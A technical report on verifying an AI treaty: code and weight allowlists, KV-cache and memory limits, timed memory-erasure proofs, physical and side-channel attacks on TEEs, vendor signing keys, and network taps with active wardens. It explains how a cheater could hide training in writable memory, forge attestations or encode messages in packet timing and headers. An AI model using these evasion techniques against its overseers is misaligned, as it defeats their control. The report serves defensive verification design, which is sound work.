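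They are less hopeful about a list of forbidden operations, such as the backward pass used in training. They estimate it would take two to 15 years and say it may be impossible, because the mathematics is so similar to that of permitted operations. If only approved code can run, inspectors don't have to recognise training, because they need to understand only the programs they accept. Approved code can also enforce which combinations of adapters and scale factors are permitted for each request, which a hash of the stored files cannot do.

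The weights need approval as well as the code, because a general inference program will run any compatible model, including one newly trained in a secret facility. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) therefore discusses keeping both the code and the weights the same between evaluation and use, inside a TEE that runs only code both sides have approved.

The main drawback is maintenance. Twenty models on four kinds of hardware, with five software versions, would make 400 certified combinations, and each software update would add more. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of MIRI's working draft, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, raises a related objection to checking workloads by re-running them. Any new software version can silently change the exact results, so the parties must either freeze all the software or keep retesting it indefinitely.

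A state would hesitate to run code written by a body in which its rival has influence, and companies would hesitate to show that body their fastest inference code. It might be better for operators to write the code and for both parties to review and sign it. The prover would then avoid running foreign code, but the reviewers would still see trade secrets.

### Fixes, customers and the pace of change

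Operators often need to change a served model for ordinary reasons, such as correcting a fault, stopping users from exploiting a prompt that defeats its safeguards, or letting a customer adapt it to legal or medical documents. But a verifier would like changes to be rare enough to inspect.

A treaty might permit most customer adapters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would put training under oversight only above 10^22 operations and ban it above 10^24. Training an adapter takes about four operations per base weight for each token of training text. For a model with 70 billion weights and 10 million tokens, that is 4 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^7 = 2.8 × 10^18 operations, about 1/3,600 of the oversight threshold. The allowlist therefore needs a way to admit small changes, unless it is meant to be stricter than the treaty.

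The simplest control is to delay new allowlist entries. The MIRI agreement requires 14 days' notice before an owner moves AI chips, and the same period could apply here. But an operator could submit a new version every day and, after the first two weeks, load one every day. To prevent repeated uploads of a model in training, the delay has to be combined with a quota. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wiping memory every few minutes to counter such uploads.

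Two weeks is also a long time to leave a dangerous fault in place. Filters on inputs and outputs can help in the meantime. The same agreement lets owners move chips in an emergency and report it afterwards, and an allowlist could treat urgent fixes the same way. Inspectors would test the new version within days and withdraw it if it failed. If each operator were allowed four emergency fixes a year, a cheater could use them to serve four unapproved models for a few days each, which seems an acceptable risk.

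Quotas limit the inspectors' work but can exclude customers. If 1,000 customers each updated one adapter a month, inspectors would receive 12,000 adapters a year. At one working day per adapter and 220 working days a year, reviewing them would take about 55 inspectors for a single provider. Automated tests would require less labor, but a cheater who knew the tests could train an adapter to pass them.

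A strict limit on adapter size would hamper customers who need to teach a model a lot of new material, while doing little to stop reinforcement learning. Reducing the rank from 16 to 1 cuts the adapter for the trillion-weight model to about 244 million numbers, which is still enough for substantial changes. Reinforcement learning may need far fewer. If each attempt at a task is scored only as a pass or a fail, a million attempts provide at most a million bits of information, or 125 kilobytes. A rank-1 adapter on one 8,192 × 8,192 matrix takes up 32 kilobytes, so four such adapters could hold all of that information, although training might not find such a compact form.

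Scher and Thiergart suggest a different sort of limit, in which a cryptographic record of a model's development could be used to show that the served version comes from an evaluated one with only a small number of changes. They expect such records to take one to three years to develop, and note that routine efficiency improvements complicate them. A limit on total change would stop an operator from making a large change through many small updates, but it would be weaker against a single small edit that planted a backdoor.

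Stricter rules for more capable models would probably work best. The most capable models would accept no customer adapters and only a few emergency fixes. Smaller and older models could accept adapters after automated tests, because a cheater would gain less by improving them. Customers who wanted to adapt the best model would have to put their instructions and examples in the prompt, which would make each request slower and more expensive.

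## KV caches and the rest of the writable memory

An allowlist controls what an operator loads onto a chip, but inference also fills much of the chip's memory with other data, mostly the KV cache. The software rewrites the cache constantly, so nobody can lock it or compare it with an approved hash, and an operator could use the same memory to hold everything needed for a secret training run.

### How large the cache gets

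For each token in a conversation, every layer of a language model computes a key and a value, two lists of numbers that later tokens use to refer back to it. The model divides these lists among several KV heads, which work in parallel. The memory needed is

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number

where the 2 counts the key and the value. Take a model with 70 billion weights, 80 layers, 8 KV heads, a head size of 128 and 16-bit numbers. Each token needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 328 KB, although its text takes up only about four bytes. A conversation of 131,072 tokens, a common maximum length, needs 43 GB.

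Honest operators want enough memory for the KV caches of many conversations at once, because reading the weights once can serve a whole batch. A large writable region is therefore normal on a serving machine, and a verifier can't treat it as suspicious.

### Room for a second model

A server with eight 192 GB chips has 1,536 GB of HBM. At two bytes per weight, the 70-billion-weight model takes up 140 GB, which leaves 1,396 GB, enough for the caches of 32 maximum-length conversations.

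The usual way to train a model with the Adam optimizer needs about 16 bytes per weight:

| Data | Bytes per weight | Total for 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 140 GB |
| 16-bit gradients | 2 | 140 GB |
| 32-bit copy of the weights, for precise updates | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam's two running averages, in 32 bits | 8 | 560 GB |
| Total | 16 | 1,120 GB |

Training a second model of the same size would leave 276 GB free for activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass uses. The operator can keep these small by using small batches and recomputing some activations instead of storing them. So even a perfect lock on the approved weights, which page protection doesn't provide, would leave enough memory to train another model.

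With M bytes of memory and W bytes of approved weights, the largest model that fits, before activations, has

P = (M − W) / 16

weights. If the approved model takes up a terabyte, the same server can still train one with about 33 billion weights. Newer servers have more room. Supermicro's *Secure AI* lists a server with eight Nvidia chips of 288 GB each, which could train a model with 81 billion weights beside the terabyte model. SemiAnalysis reports that Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, keeps the same capacity per chip.

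These figures understate the problem because an operator can spread one training run over many servers if the network between them is fast enough. A hundred of the larger servers would have room to train a model with 8 trillion weights. Operators can also move Adam's averages to the servers' main memory or store them with fewer bits.

### Caches trained by gradient descent

An operator can also change a model's behaviour by training the cache. The model normally computes the cache from text, but the chip will accept values that no text would produce. Prefix tuning, which Li and Liang introduced in 2021, puts a block of keys and values in front of the user's text and uses gradient descent on training examples to improve the block while the weights stay frozen. In 2025, Eyuboglu and colleagues published Cartridges, a method for training a small cache to stand in for a long document. On long-context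 tests, these caches matched the results of putting the whole document in the prompt and used about 39 times less memory.

In the 70-billion-weight example, a trained block 2,048 tokens long contains 336 million numbers and occupies 671 MB. Training it at 16 bytes per number takes 5.4 GB of memory plus activations, which almost any serving machine has available. Such a block works much like an adapter, so an allowlist that covers adapters should also cover stored caches.

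An ordinary KV cache depends only on the text and the weights, so running the model on the same text should reproduce it. A verifier can therefore detect a trained cache, because it would not match the recomputed one. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes checking samples of memory by recomputation, as it does for recorded network traffic. This works only with deterministic software, as Jin and colleagues found when they re-ran inference.

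The approved inference code should also refuse KV caches loaded from disk or sent by undeclared machines. This would restrict some large services, which compute a cache on one machine and send it to another to generate the answer.

### Timed questions about memory

A verifier can limit spare memory without reading users' data by asking a machine about data it should have in memory and timing the answer. If the data are somewhere else, the answer should arrive late. The working draft on MIRI's website gives approximate times for fetching a small piece of data:

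| Location of the data | Time |
|---|---|
| The server's own main memory | 0.07–0.2 microseconds |
| Another server's memory, over a fast network | 1–2 microseconds |
| A very fast SSD | 3–6 microseconds |

With carefully tuned software, the server's network card adds only 0.01 to a few tenths of a microsecond of random timing variation, so a fetch from another server should be noticeable. But according to the draft, nobody has yet demonstrated this for two servers in a data center. Most earlier systems put the timer very close to the memory, for example on a phone's SIM card or in an enclave on the same server, but one timer per server would be expensive.

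Timed questions about the approved weights would show only that the weights are present. To limit training, the verifier also has to fill the spare memory, preferably with random data, which an operator can't compress to make room.

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tested this on an Nvidia H100. They filled 60 GB of its HBM with random data and sent the GPU new random numbers at unpredictable times, up to two minutes apart. For each number, the GPU had to compute a hash by jumping around the stored data. Each jump depended on the data just read, so the GPU could not fetch the data in advance. The answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data were in the server's main memory. The delay also appeared when they ran a 72-billion-weight model that pushed part of the data out of HBM. The test barely slowed ordinary inference.

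Monfared and colleagues didn't measure how often the test would miss a cheater or wrongly flag an honest operator, and they describe the results as indications of use, not proof. By their formula, the delay is proportional to the amount of data moved, so moving 6 GB instead of 60 GB would add only about 35 milliseconds, and less if the operator moved it to a neighbouring GPU over NVLink, which is several times faster than the connection to main memory. They also accept answers computed on another GPU of the same model. A treaty verifier could not accept this, because an undeclared H100 could then compute the answers for a declared one.

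Filling memory also takes space away from users. If the verifier filled all but 200 GB of the spare memory in the eight-chip example, the server could cache about 610,000 tokens instead of 4.3 million, so filling suits servers that are mostly idle. The remaining 200 GB would still be enough to train a model with 12 billion weights, not counting memory for activations.

### Proofs of secure erasure

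A verifier could have the operator stop the service and overwrite all of the writable memory, instead of filling only the spare part. In a proof of secure erasure, the device fills its memory with data specified by the verifier, then responds to queries about randomly chosen locations. This doesn't reveal the operator's secrets, because the verifier already knows every correct response.

Researchers developed memory-erasure protocols to remove malicious software from cheap devices such as sensors. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) dates the first one to 2010. The verifier sent enough random data to fill the device's memory, and the device returned a code computed from all of it. A 2011 design sent only a short random value, from which the device generated the rest, but the computation grew with the square of the memory size. A faster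 version from 2014 could guarantee erasure of only 1/32 of the memory.

All of these protocols assumed that the device had no outside help, because another machine could otherwise store the data and answer the questions while the device kept its existing memory contents. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues replaced this assumption with a time limit on each answer in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024). A distant helper can prepare the device between questions but can't receive a question and reply in time.

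As with sampled blocks of weights, a cheater who reserves a fraction k of the memory for hidden data has a chance of roughly (1 − k)^r of answering all r questions correctly. Bursuc and colleagues give the example of a device with 100 KB of memory and a hidden program of 6 KB. After 112 questions, the chance that the program goes undetected is 0.94^112, or about 0.1%. For a server with 2 TB of memory and 1 GB of hidden data, k is 0.0005, and reaching the same confidence takes about 13,800 questions. At one millisecond each, the questions would take about 14 seconds, which is less time than filling the memory takes.

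The verifier can stream random data to the device or have the device generate the data from a short seed. Streaming takes a lot of network capacity, but its security proof doesn't rely on assumptions about hash functions. With a seed, a cheater could delete some of the data and regenerate it when asked, so the protocol has to make regeneration slow.

Bursuc and colleagues do this with a graph, a network of points joined by one-way links. Each point n has a label, computed from the labels of the points that lead to it:

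L(n) = H( n ‖ L(p₁) ‖ … ‖ L(p_k) )

The device stores the labels of certain points. The graph guarantees that if a cheater keeps fewer labels than required, a corresponding number of the missing labels lie at the end of long chains of hashes. Each hash in a chain needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't speed up a single chain. The device can build the labels in place, overwriting earlier ones, so it needs very little working memory.

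Gil-Pons and colleagues implemented seven erasure protocols on three small processors and found them workable, though slow devices could need several seconds. No protocol was best in all conditions. The largest processor had 440 KB of memory, while an H200 has about 320,000 times as much in HBM alone.

### Amodo's test on AI hardware

In 2026, Amodo tried the graph-based method on a data center machine with Nvidia H200 NVL GPUs and a 32-core AMD processor, and samdorey reports the results in *Memory Wipes*. Amodo had first tested the method on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, where it wiped more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of memory and all of an attached SSD.

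The graph requires the device to compute far more labels than it stores, because most are only used to compute the ones it keeps. Filling 130 GiB takes about 4.4 billion 32-byte labels, but a single graph requires computing 9.1 trillion. At the measured speed of 40.9 million hashes a second, this would take about 61 hours.

Amodo therefore split the memory into chunks, each with its own smaller graph. The chunks can't be too small, or a cheater could regenerate a missing label before the deadline. A cheater can compute 40,900 hashes in sequence within the one-millisecond limit. The method allows only chain lengths that are powers of two, so Amodo chose 65,536 for main memory, which makes each chunk 2 MiB, and 32,768 for the GPUs. The hashing needed per stored label falls roughly with the square of the logarithm of the chunk size, so the smaller graphs need about a quarter as much. If 32 processor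 threads each ran at the measured speed, the 61 hours would shrink to about half an hour.

The firm used one hash function for HBM and another for main memory, choosing the faster one for each processor. This makes it harder to use the GPU to regenerate missing data in main memory, or the CPU to regenerate data in HBM.

From these results, samdorey estimates that wiping a compute tray of Nvidia's GB200 system, without disks, would take 2,565 seconds (about 43 minutes). Amodo did not run the test on a GB200. The estimate comes from a corrected version of the post, because the original calculation omitted part of the requirement that every stored label be hard to regenerate.

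The safety margin is thin. A chain of 65,536 hashes is only 1.6 times as long as what a cheater with Amodo's processor could compute in a millisecond, and a state might build a faster processor. Doubling the chain length would double the margin and, by the same rule, add only about 13% to the hashing.

A more serious problem is that a millisecond is long enough to fetch the answer from another machine. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km in that time, so a machine up to roughly 100 km away could supply every answer. A limit of about a microsecond might rule out even neighbouring servers, but nobody has shown that such precise timing works in a data centre. Until someone does, inspectors would have to disconnect the machines from everything except the verifier's equipment, or wipe all connected machines at once.

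Disks take much longer to fill. Amodo's 1 TB SSD had an advertised write speed of 4,000 MB/s, but it slowed sharply after about 12 GiB and averaged 160 MiB/s, so filling it took about an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, filling the 15 TB of disks in a GB200 system one at a time would take about 24 hours. If the 15 TB were split equally across eight disks, filling them in parallel would take three hours. Disks that could sustain 4,000 MB/s would take about an hour, even if filled one at a time. Amodo plans to test parallel writing.

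Some memory always survives, because the program doing the wiping can't overwrite itself, the operating system or the drivers it needs. Amodo expects to get this remainder below 1 GiB with a stripped-down version of Linux, but still has to reduce the space the GPU drivers take up. It has no method yet for the memory in network switches.

Training the 70-billion-weight model requires 1,120 GB, far more than a remainder of 1 GiB. But that remainder could hold a small adapter, such as the rank-1 adapter for a trillion-weight model described earlier, which takes up 488 MB at two bytes per number. Reinstalling the operating system after the wipe doesn't fully solve this, because the software that survived the wipe does the reinstalling.

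### The cost to a live service

A full cycle has five steps:

1. The operator moves users to other machines and shuts down the service.
2. The server starts a minimal operating system and fills its memory.
3. The verifier asks its timed questions.
4. The server reloads approved software and weights, which the loader hashes as usual.
5. The operator reconnects the server and users return.

The share of time lost depends mainly on how often the verifier requires a wipe:

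| Service time between wipes | Time lost with a 43-minute wipe | Time lost with a 24-hour wipe |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 42% | 96% |
| One day | 2.9% | 50% |
| One week | 0.4% | 12.5% |

Without disks, the operator would need only about 3% more machines to support a daily wipe. With disks, even a weekly wipe is a heavy burden. Wipes may need to be much more frequent to impede reinforcement learning, because it needs only small updates.

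Operators would prefer to wipe one rack at a time while the others kept serving. A data center with 10,000 GPUs has about 139 racks of 72, so wiping them in turn at 43 minutes each would take just over four days. But a cheater could copy its training data to another rack before each wipe and copy it back afterwards. Wiping racks in turn therefore works only if the links between them are too slow for this or if the verifier monitors those links.

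The wipe also destroys the KV caches. Restoring them from a saved copy would let a cheater bring back training data disguised as caches, so the server should reload only the text of the conversations and recompute the caches from it. The text of a 131,072-token conversation takes up about half a megabyte, roughly 80,000 times less than its cache, so it leaves far less room to hide anything. Recomputing that cache would take about 13 seconds on eight chips, each running at 40% of a peak 10^15 operations per second. A server with 32 such conversations would need about seven minutes.

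### Keeping disks outside the rack

Disks account for nearly all of the 24 hours, so one proposal is to ban them from the inference racks. Each server would boot over the network, as Amodo's Raspberry Pi did, and load its weights from a shared store elsewhere in the building. Over a 400-gigabit link, which carries 50 GB per second, a one-terabyte model would load in 20 seconds. The servers could no longer store models, logs and old caches locally, and would depend more on the network.

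If disks are left out, streaming may also be faster than generating the data on the device. Amodo rejected streaming because filling a rack, which it puts at 500 TB, would take two to three hours over a single 400-gigabit link. But a GB200 rack has only about 30 TB of HBM and main memory, which the same link could fill in ten minutes. Streaming also avoids computing trillions of hashes, and a cheater who discards random data can't regenerate it. The verifier would need a device inside the data center that could produce random data at 50 GB per second, and the time limit would still have to be too short for other machines to help.

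The shared store would also need checks, because an operator could hide training data there, but it would be much smaller than the disks it replaced. At 15 TB for every four GPUs, a site with 10,000 GPUs has 37,500 TB of disks in its racks, while single copies of 50 models, at 1 TB each, would take up only 50 TB. The verifier could require the store to be read-only, hash everything in it and monitor its links to the racks. Logs and users' conversations would have to go to a separate store, with strict limits on what the racks could read back.

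## When the hardware's owner is a state: physical attacks and compromised vendors

Most checks on declared hardware end with a chip signing a report. These checks work only if the chip's owner cannot copy its signing key or make it sign a false report. Chip makers designed this protection for cloud customers who distrust their provider's staff, and they acknowledge that they did not design it to stop a state that owns the machines.

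### The adversary that vendors had in mind

AMD developed SEV-SNP to protect a customer's virtual machine from the cloud administrator, who controls the hypervisor. AMD (2020) assumes that the hypervisor, the host's drivers and every attached device may be malicious and working together, but treats the AMD chip, the security processor inside it and the virtual machine as "fully trusted". Under a treaty, the state being inspected supplies the software in the virtual machine and may also have power over the chip's maker.

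Gloria Z contrasts the commercial adversary, a service provider who wants to cut corners, with the treaty adversary, a state that wants to train models in secret. The state may have held the data centers long before any inspector arrived, and it has intelligence services and influence over vendors. A company gains little by defending its product against such an opponent. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a MIRI working draft by Naci Cankaya, assumes the worst case, in which a government colludes with all its domestic companies.

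A state can also buy the same servers, rehearse an attack in its own laboratory for years, and use it on declared hardware only once it works reliably. Suppose tampering with one server carries a 5% risk of detection. To cross MIRI's threshold of 10^24 operations within a year, a secret training run needs about ten servers, and the chance of tampering with all ten unnoticed is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If practice cuts the risk to 0.1% per server, the chance rises to 99%. Cankaya acknowledges the problem but points out that the attacker would still have to get past every layer of defence at once, on every attempt.

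Vendors do not claim to stop many of the attacks that a state could rehearse. AMD excludes attacks on the memory bus (the wires between processor and memory) while the machine is running, calling them "very complex". Intel (2026) describes what its memory protection can do against software and physical attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) write in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that the company aims to stop "basic" physical attacks but not "sophisticated" ones.

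| Technology | Physical attacks covered | Physical attacks excluded or only partly covered |
|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | Offline analysis of memory chips | Tampering with the memory bus of a running machine |
| Intel SGX and TDX | Seeing encrypted memory once | Seeing it repeatedly, altering it, or restoring old contents |
| Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell | Devices that read PCIe or memory traffic | "Sophisticated physical attacks" |

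### The memory bus

Intel explains that, under a given key, its memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted block. Someone who watches the bus over time can therefore recognise repeated values. The CPU also cannot detect when someone has put old data back, because it no longer has an integrity tree.

In a treaty, a verifier needs some secrets to stay hidden from the prover, above all the keys that sign attestations, even though the weights belong to the prover. Gloria Z regards extracting keys from the memory bus as relatively easy for a state.

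Researchers published several physical attacks in 2025. The Hacker News' *New WireTap Attack Extracts Intel SGX* (2025) reports that an attack requiring physical access undermined SGX's guarantees of secrecy and integrity, and that Intel replied that the attack was outside the threat model. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* acknowledges that someone with privileged software access and physical access to the motherboard could compromise the secrecy and integrity of protected virtual machines, but AMD plans no fix.

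TEE.fail, by researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extended this work to servers with newer DDR5 memory. The attack requires physical access and exposes encrypted data while the machine is running. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations because "physical vector attacks are out of scope". Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) likewise leaves that company's earlier exclusion unchanged.

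SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that their attack also breaks Nvidia's GPU attestation, which relies on the CPU's confidential virtual machine. Two months earlier, Nertney and Mandakolathur had listed protection against devices on the memory bus among Nvidia's goals. Nvidia depends on Intel and AMD for that protection, and both exclude it.

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) rejects the vendors' defence, arguing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". This is too harsh about what the vendors promised, since AMD had published its exclusion of physical attacks in 2020, but a treaty verifier does need protection against them. AMD justified the exclusion by citing the resources such attacks require, but university teams have now carried them out.

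### Side channels

A side channel is an unintended clue to what a computer is processing, such as how long an operation takes or which parts of memory it uses. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to a finding that a malicious host can infer sensitive data from confidential virtual machines, and says that software inside the TEE can prevent this by following Intel's guidelines. AMD does not claim to block all side channels. Its *SNPeek* responds to a similar finding, which also assumes a malicious hypervisor, by classifying the leaks as known and out of scope, while pointing to features in newer processors.

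Intel's answer suits a cloud customer, who wants to keep the software in the virtual machine from leaking, but a prover might want it to leak. If the verifier's part of a decryption key passed through that software, a deliberate weakness could reveal the key to the prover and look like carelessness. Reviewers would therefore have to check the approved code for side channels as well as for forbidden functions.

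Some side channels would also be useful to a verifier. Performance counters record how hard each part of a chip is working, which could show whether the chip's activity matches the declared work. But they can reveal secrets, and Nertney and Mandakolathur report that Nvidia turns them off in full confidential mode. A treaty might need counters that report only rough totals. Gloria Z adds that some leaks come from features that make processors fast, so removing those features would slow processors down.

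### Firmware and the signing key

If an operator can change the security processor's firmware, or the data it receives, a genuine chip can sign a false measurement. Nvidia's GPUs run only signed firmware, and Nertney and Mandakolathur say the hardware prevents changes to the firmware until the next reset. These protections stop an operator from installing its own version, but they don't help if the signed version has a flaw or a government orders the vendor to sign a malicious one.

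AMD disclosed three relevant problems in 2026:

- In February, AMD (2026) reported that a privileged attacker could enable a debugging interface on the chip and compromise the secrecy or integrity of data, and issued fixes.
- In April, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) described a firmware flaw that let someone with administrator access threaten the integrity of protected virtual machines, and listed fixes for the affected server processors.
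- In August, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) reported that someone with physical access might be able to run their own code on the security processor. AMD considered this outside its threat model but fixed it anyway.

Exploiting the April flaw required no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports that the flaw gave a malicious host full access to protected memory and let it forge attestation reports, but AMD's severity rating lists only a loss of integrity. For a treaty, the forged reports are more serious than the memory access, because a verifier could receive a false report with a valid signature.

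A verifier can require the repaired firmware, since attestations include version information. But a vendor can only repair flaws it knows about, and a state that finds one has every reason to keep it secret. AMD's first fix for the August problem came nine months before the public announcement. A verifier who learned of the flaw from the announcement would have had to reconsider every report from machines that had not yet received the fix.

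**A leaked signing key is worse than a firmware flaw, because whoever holds it can sign any measurement on an ordinary computer, without the real machine.** A nonce doesn't help, because the holder can sign a new one too. A register of authorised machines doesn't help either, because the leaked key belongs to a machine on the register. In a roll call of GPUs, an operator could answer with copied keys while the GPUs trained a model.

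If every chip has its own key, a stolen key compromises only one chip. But the operator needs only ten servers for the secret run described above, and it can extract their keys before the treaty begins. Inspectors who arrive later cannot tell from a signature whether someone has copied the key. A firmware update changes an AMD chip's signing key but not the fused secret it is derived from, so the update offers no protection if that secret has leaked.

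### The vendor and the factory

Anyone who controls the signing key of a vendor's certificate authority, which certifies the chips' keys, can certify a key that belongs to no chip. A hardware owner with that signing key could fake any number of compliant machines without opening a real one. Gloria Z considers this the hardest part of TEEs to accept, because a few vendors both create the keys and certify them.

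The verifier could record every chip's public key during a first inspection and reject any key that appeared later, which would make a forged certificate for a new key useless. But the vendor may have kept copies of the secrets it put into the chips, and the verifier could not detect that from a list of public keys. On AMD processors, the verifier would also need to update the list after each firmware change, preferably with inspectors present.

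The two sides have different reasons to fear influence over a vendor. AMD, Intel and Nvidia are American companies, so a Chinese inspector in an American data center would have to trust firms subject to American law. If the same chips were in a Chinese data center, the American verifier would worry about stolen keys, while China would worry about a hidden function that leaked its weights. Cankaya's threat model includes both dangers, since the verifier may be trying to steal the prover's secrets. Gloria Z concludes that relying only on vendors from one country would probably be unacceptable.

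Even an honest vendor could receive altered chips from a factory. Cankaya cites researchers who hid a malicious function in a chip without adding any logic or changing the layout, which made it nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Testing the chip's normal behaviour might also miss such a function if it responded only to a secret signal. An inspector could watch the production line, but everyone else would have to trust the inspector.

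Attacks on the memory bus have received the most publicity, but a state with power over a vendor might not need them. A dishonest certificate authority can undermine every attestation from that vendor.

### Guards, open designs and shared keys

The simplest response to physical attacks is to keep people away from the machines. After WireTap, The Hacker News relayed advice to run servers in physically secure places and choose cloud providers with independent physical security. At a declared site, the owner can't be the only one providing the guards. Cankaya proposes continuously monitoring who enters a data center and which devices they touch, using cameras, sensors or guards of diverse backgrounds, with tamper-evident seals as an extra layer.

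Guards can prevent new tampering but can't undo earlier tampering. Most AI chips in use today have spent months or years with their owners. For these chips, inspectors might have to install new security hardware under joint supervision and ignore the original keys. New chips could stay under guard from the factory until installation, which would protect their keys from the owner but not from the vendor.

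A root of trust is the part of a chip that checks firmware and holds keys. OpenTitan and Caliptra publish their root-of-trust designs, so rival states could examine the same circuits. Gloria Z notes that commercial products such as Chromebooks already use such open designs. AMD lists Caliptra and protections against physical and side-channel attacks among the new features of its EPYC 9006 server processors. According to StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice*, these processors will also be among AMD's first with an attestable manufacturing history.

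These changes should make attacks harder, but a rival state would still have to trust AMD's account of where and how it made each chip. An open design also doesn't prove that the factory followed it, and it covers only a small part of the processor. Outsiders know much less about the rest. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to reconstruct Nvidia's system from scattered and incomplete information. The system's only open-source component was the driver's kernel module, and the paper could offer only informed guesses about some of the others.

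Splitting keys among several parties would protect against a dishonest vendor. A treaty could require each machine to have certificates from authorities in two rival countries, and reject any report that lacked either. Neither country could then fake a machine on its own. Better still, each server could contain two security chips from different countries, and both would have to sign. But the owner would hold both chips, and if it could extract one key, it might extract the other, so shared keys work best together with guards.

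A physically unclonable function (PUF) derives a chip's identity from tiny, random differences that arise during manufacturing. Nobody has to put a secret into the chip, so the factory has no list of secrets to copy. Gloria Z sees PUFs as a possible way to avoid trusting vendors with keys. They would still require some trust in the factory, since a malicious circuit next to the PUF could reveal the PUF's output or sign false reports. Cankaya treats them as a useful layer of defence and doubts that full protection against tampering by a highly capable state will come soon.

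RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes securing the whole building. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, connects them through one-way links called data diodes, and uses mathematical proofs to check the most critical components. RAND says such sites can be built now with proven technology. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because their limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for many other uses.

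RAND aims to protect models from foreign states, so it treats the owner as the party to defend. A verifier would need the same security measures to constrain the owner. Some features would serve both purposes, since fixed software means fewer versions to approve and one-way links leave fewer routes for undeclared data. But the verifier would have to take part in the design and inspect the construction, and admitting foreign inspectors is hard to reconcile with keeping out foreign spies.

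### Whether to build on TEEs at all

Gloria Z would build on TEEs despite these problems. Companies already pay for private AI services, which funds much of the work that a treaty would need. Many of the flaws are ordinary bugs that vendors can fix, and AI systems that find bugs could speed this up, although they would help attackers too. Gloria Z also expects shared security hardware to become more open over time, as encryption software and the Linux kernel did. But Gloria Z considers the weaknesses of today's products unacceptable against a state, and the dependence on vendors' keys a problem with no settled solution.

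Cankaya thinks researchers should give much lower priority to building AI chips or general-purpose processors that both sides can trust. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and by Cankaya's account they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. AI hardware is far more complex. Cankaya also objects that building such chips would take too long, and wants a system that states could add to existing data centers within weeks or months. That system should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

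In Cankaya's alternative, each side relies only on processors it has made itself. When a verifier checks recorded work, the prover's computer and the verifier's computer both receive the data in an isolated room at the prover's site. Both run the same check, and a result leaves the room only if their outputs match. A false result from a compromised chip therefore can't leave the room unless the other side's computer makes the same error.

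Both parties still have to trust the equipment that carries data between the computers, but this equipment can be very simple. An optical splitter, for example, is made of fused glass fibres that an inspector can examine under a microscope. The prover can use one to see what the verifier's computer sends out. Because light can carry hidden signals, the prover also converts the message to an electrical signal and back to light before it leaves, and the verifier receives a copy to confirm that the message has not changed.

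Under this arrangement, each country still needs processors that it can trust on its own, and Cankaya concedes that securing some of the more complex ones takes years and expensive facilities. A compromised computer can also be made to block a result, which reveals one bit each time, so the parties would have to limit how many faults they tolerate. They would also need a procedure for deciding whether a disagreement came from cheating or from a technical error.

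For an agreement in the next few years, Cankaya has the stronger case. New chips would take years to replace the old ones, and commercial demand will not remove a government's power over the companies in its territory. Attestation would still be worth collecting, because it can expose a careless company or a rogue employee at little cost. A cheating state would also have more to falsify, since its forged reports would have to match the machine's power use and network traffic, which it could not change with a stolen signing key.

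## Checking the weights from outside the chip

A language model's answers depend on its weights, so a verifier that doesn't trust a chip's signed report can check the chip's answers. It can repeat recorded work with the approved model on another computer, and if the answers match, the chip probably used the approved weights. Alternatively, it can ask the prover for a cryptographic proof. It can also measure the electric current the chip draws, which reveals what kind of work the chip is doing but not which model it is running.

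### Recording what goes in and out

Recomputation needs a record that the prover can't edit afterwards. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting network taps on every link between a cluster and the outside world. A tap hashes the contents of each group of packets (the small units of data that networks carry) and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the prover keeps the data. If the verifier later asks for the data that produced a hash, the prover has to provide exactly those bytes.

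In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya suggests drawing the boundary around groups of a few hundred accelerators, so that the heavy traffic between chips sharing a model stays inside and mostly questions, answers and files cross it. The taps would use fixed circuits instead of software, which leaves little to hack. Taps this simple can't distinguish an answer from a file download, so the prover also supplies a manifest listing what each range of hashes contains. The verifier would discover a false entry by asking for the data.

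The record can get very large because services that stream their answers wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting. Cankaya and colleagues consider a site with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. The formatting alone would come to 80 GB a second, or about 7 million GB a day. The prover could store only the tokens and regenerate the formatting on request, but its network software would then have to produce identical packets every time.

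Taps are of little use if the prover can hide messages in the traffic. The sending computer can choose some of the numbers in packet headers freely, and it can also encode messages in the gaps between packets. Cankaya and colleagues therefore add an "active warden", a device that overwrites those numbers and sends packets out on a fixed schedule. Some of the new numbers must be random for security, but a party that chose them alone could use them to send messages. So the prover and verifier each commit to a random number, a and b respectively, then reveal them, and the warden uses a ⊕ b. Neither side can control the result, because each commits before seeing the other's number.

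Taps at the boundary make it hard to get the results of hidden work out, which is enough against an operator that wants to use a secretly trained model elsewhere. They don't stop the work itself, so a state that wanted a stronger model ready for the day it left the treaty could train one inside the boundary and keep it there until then.

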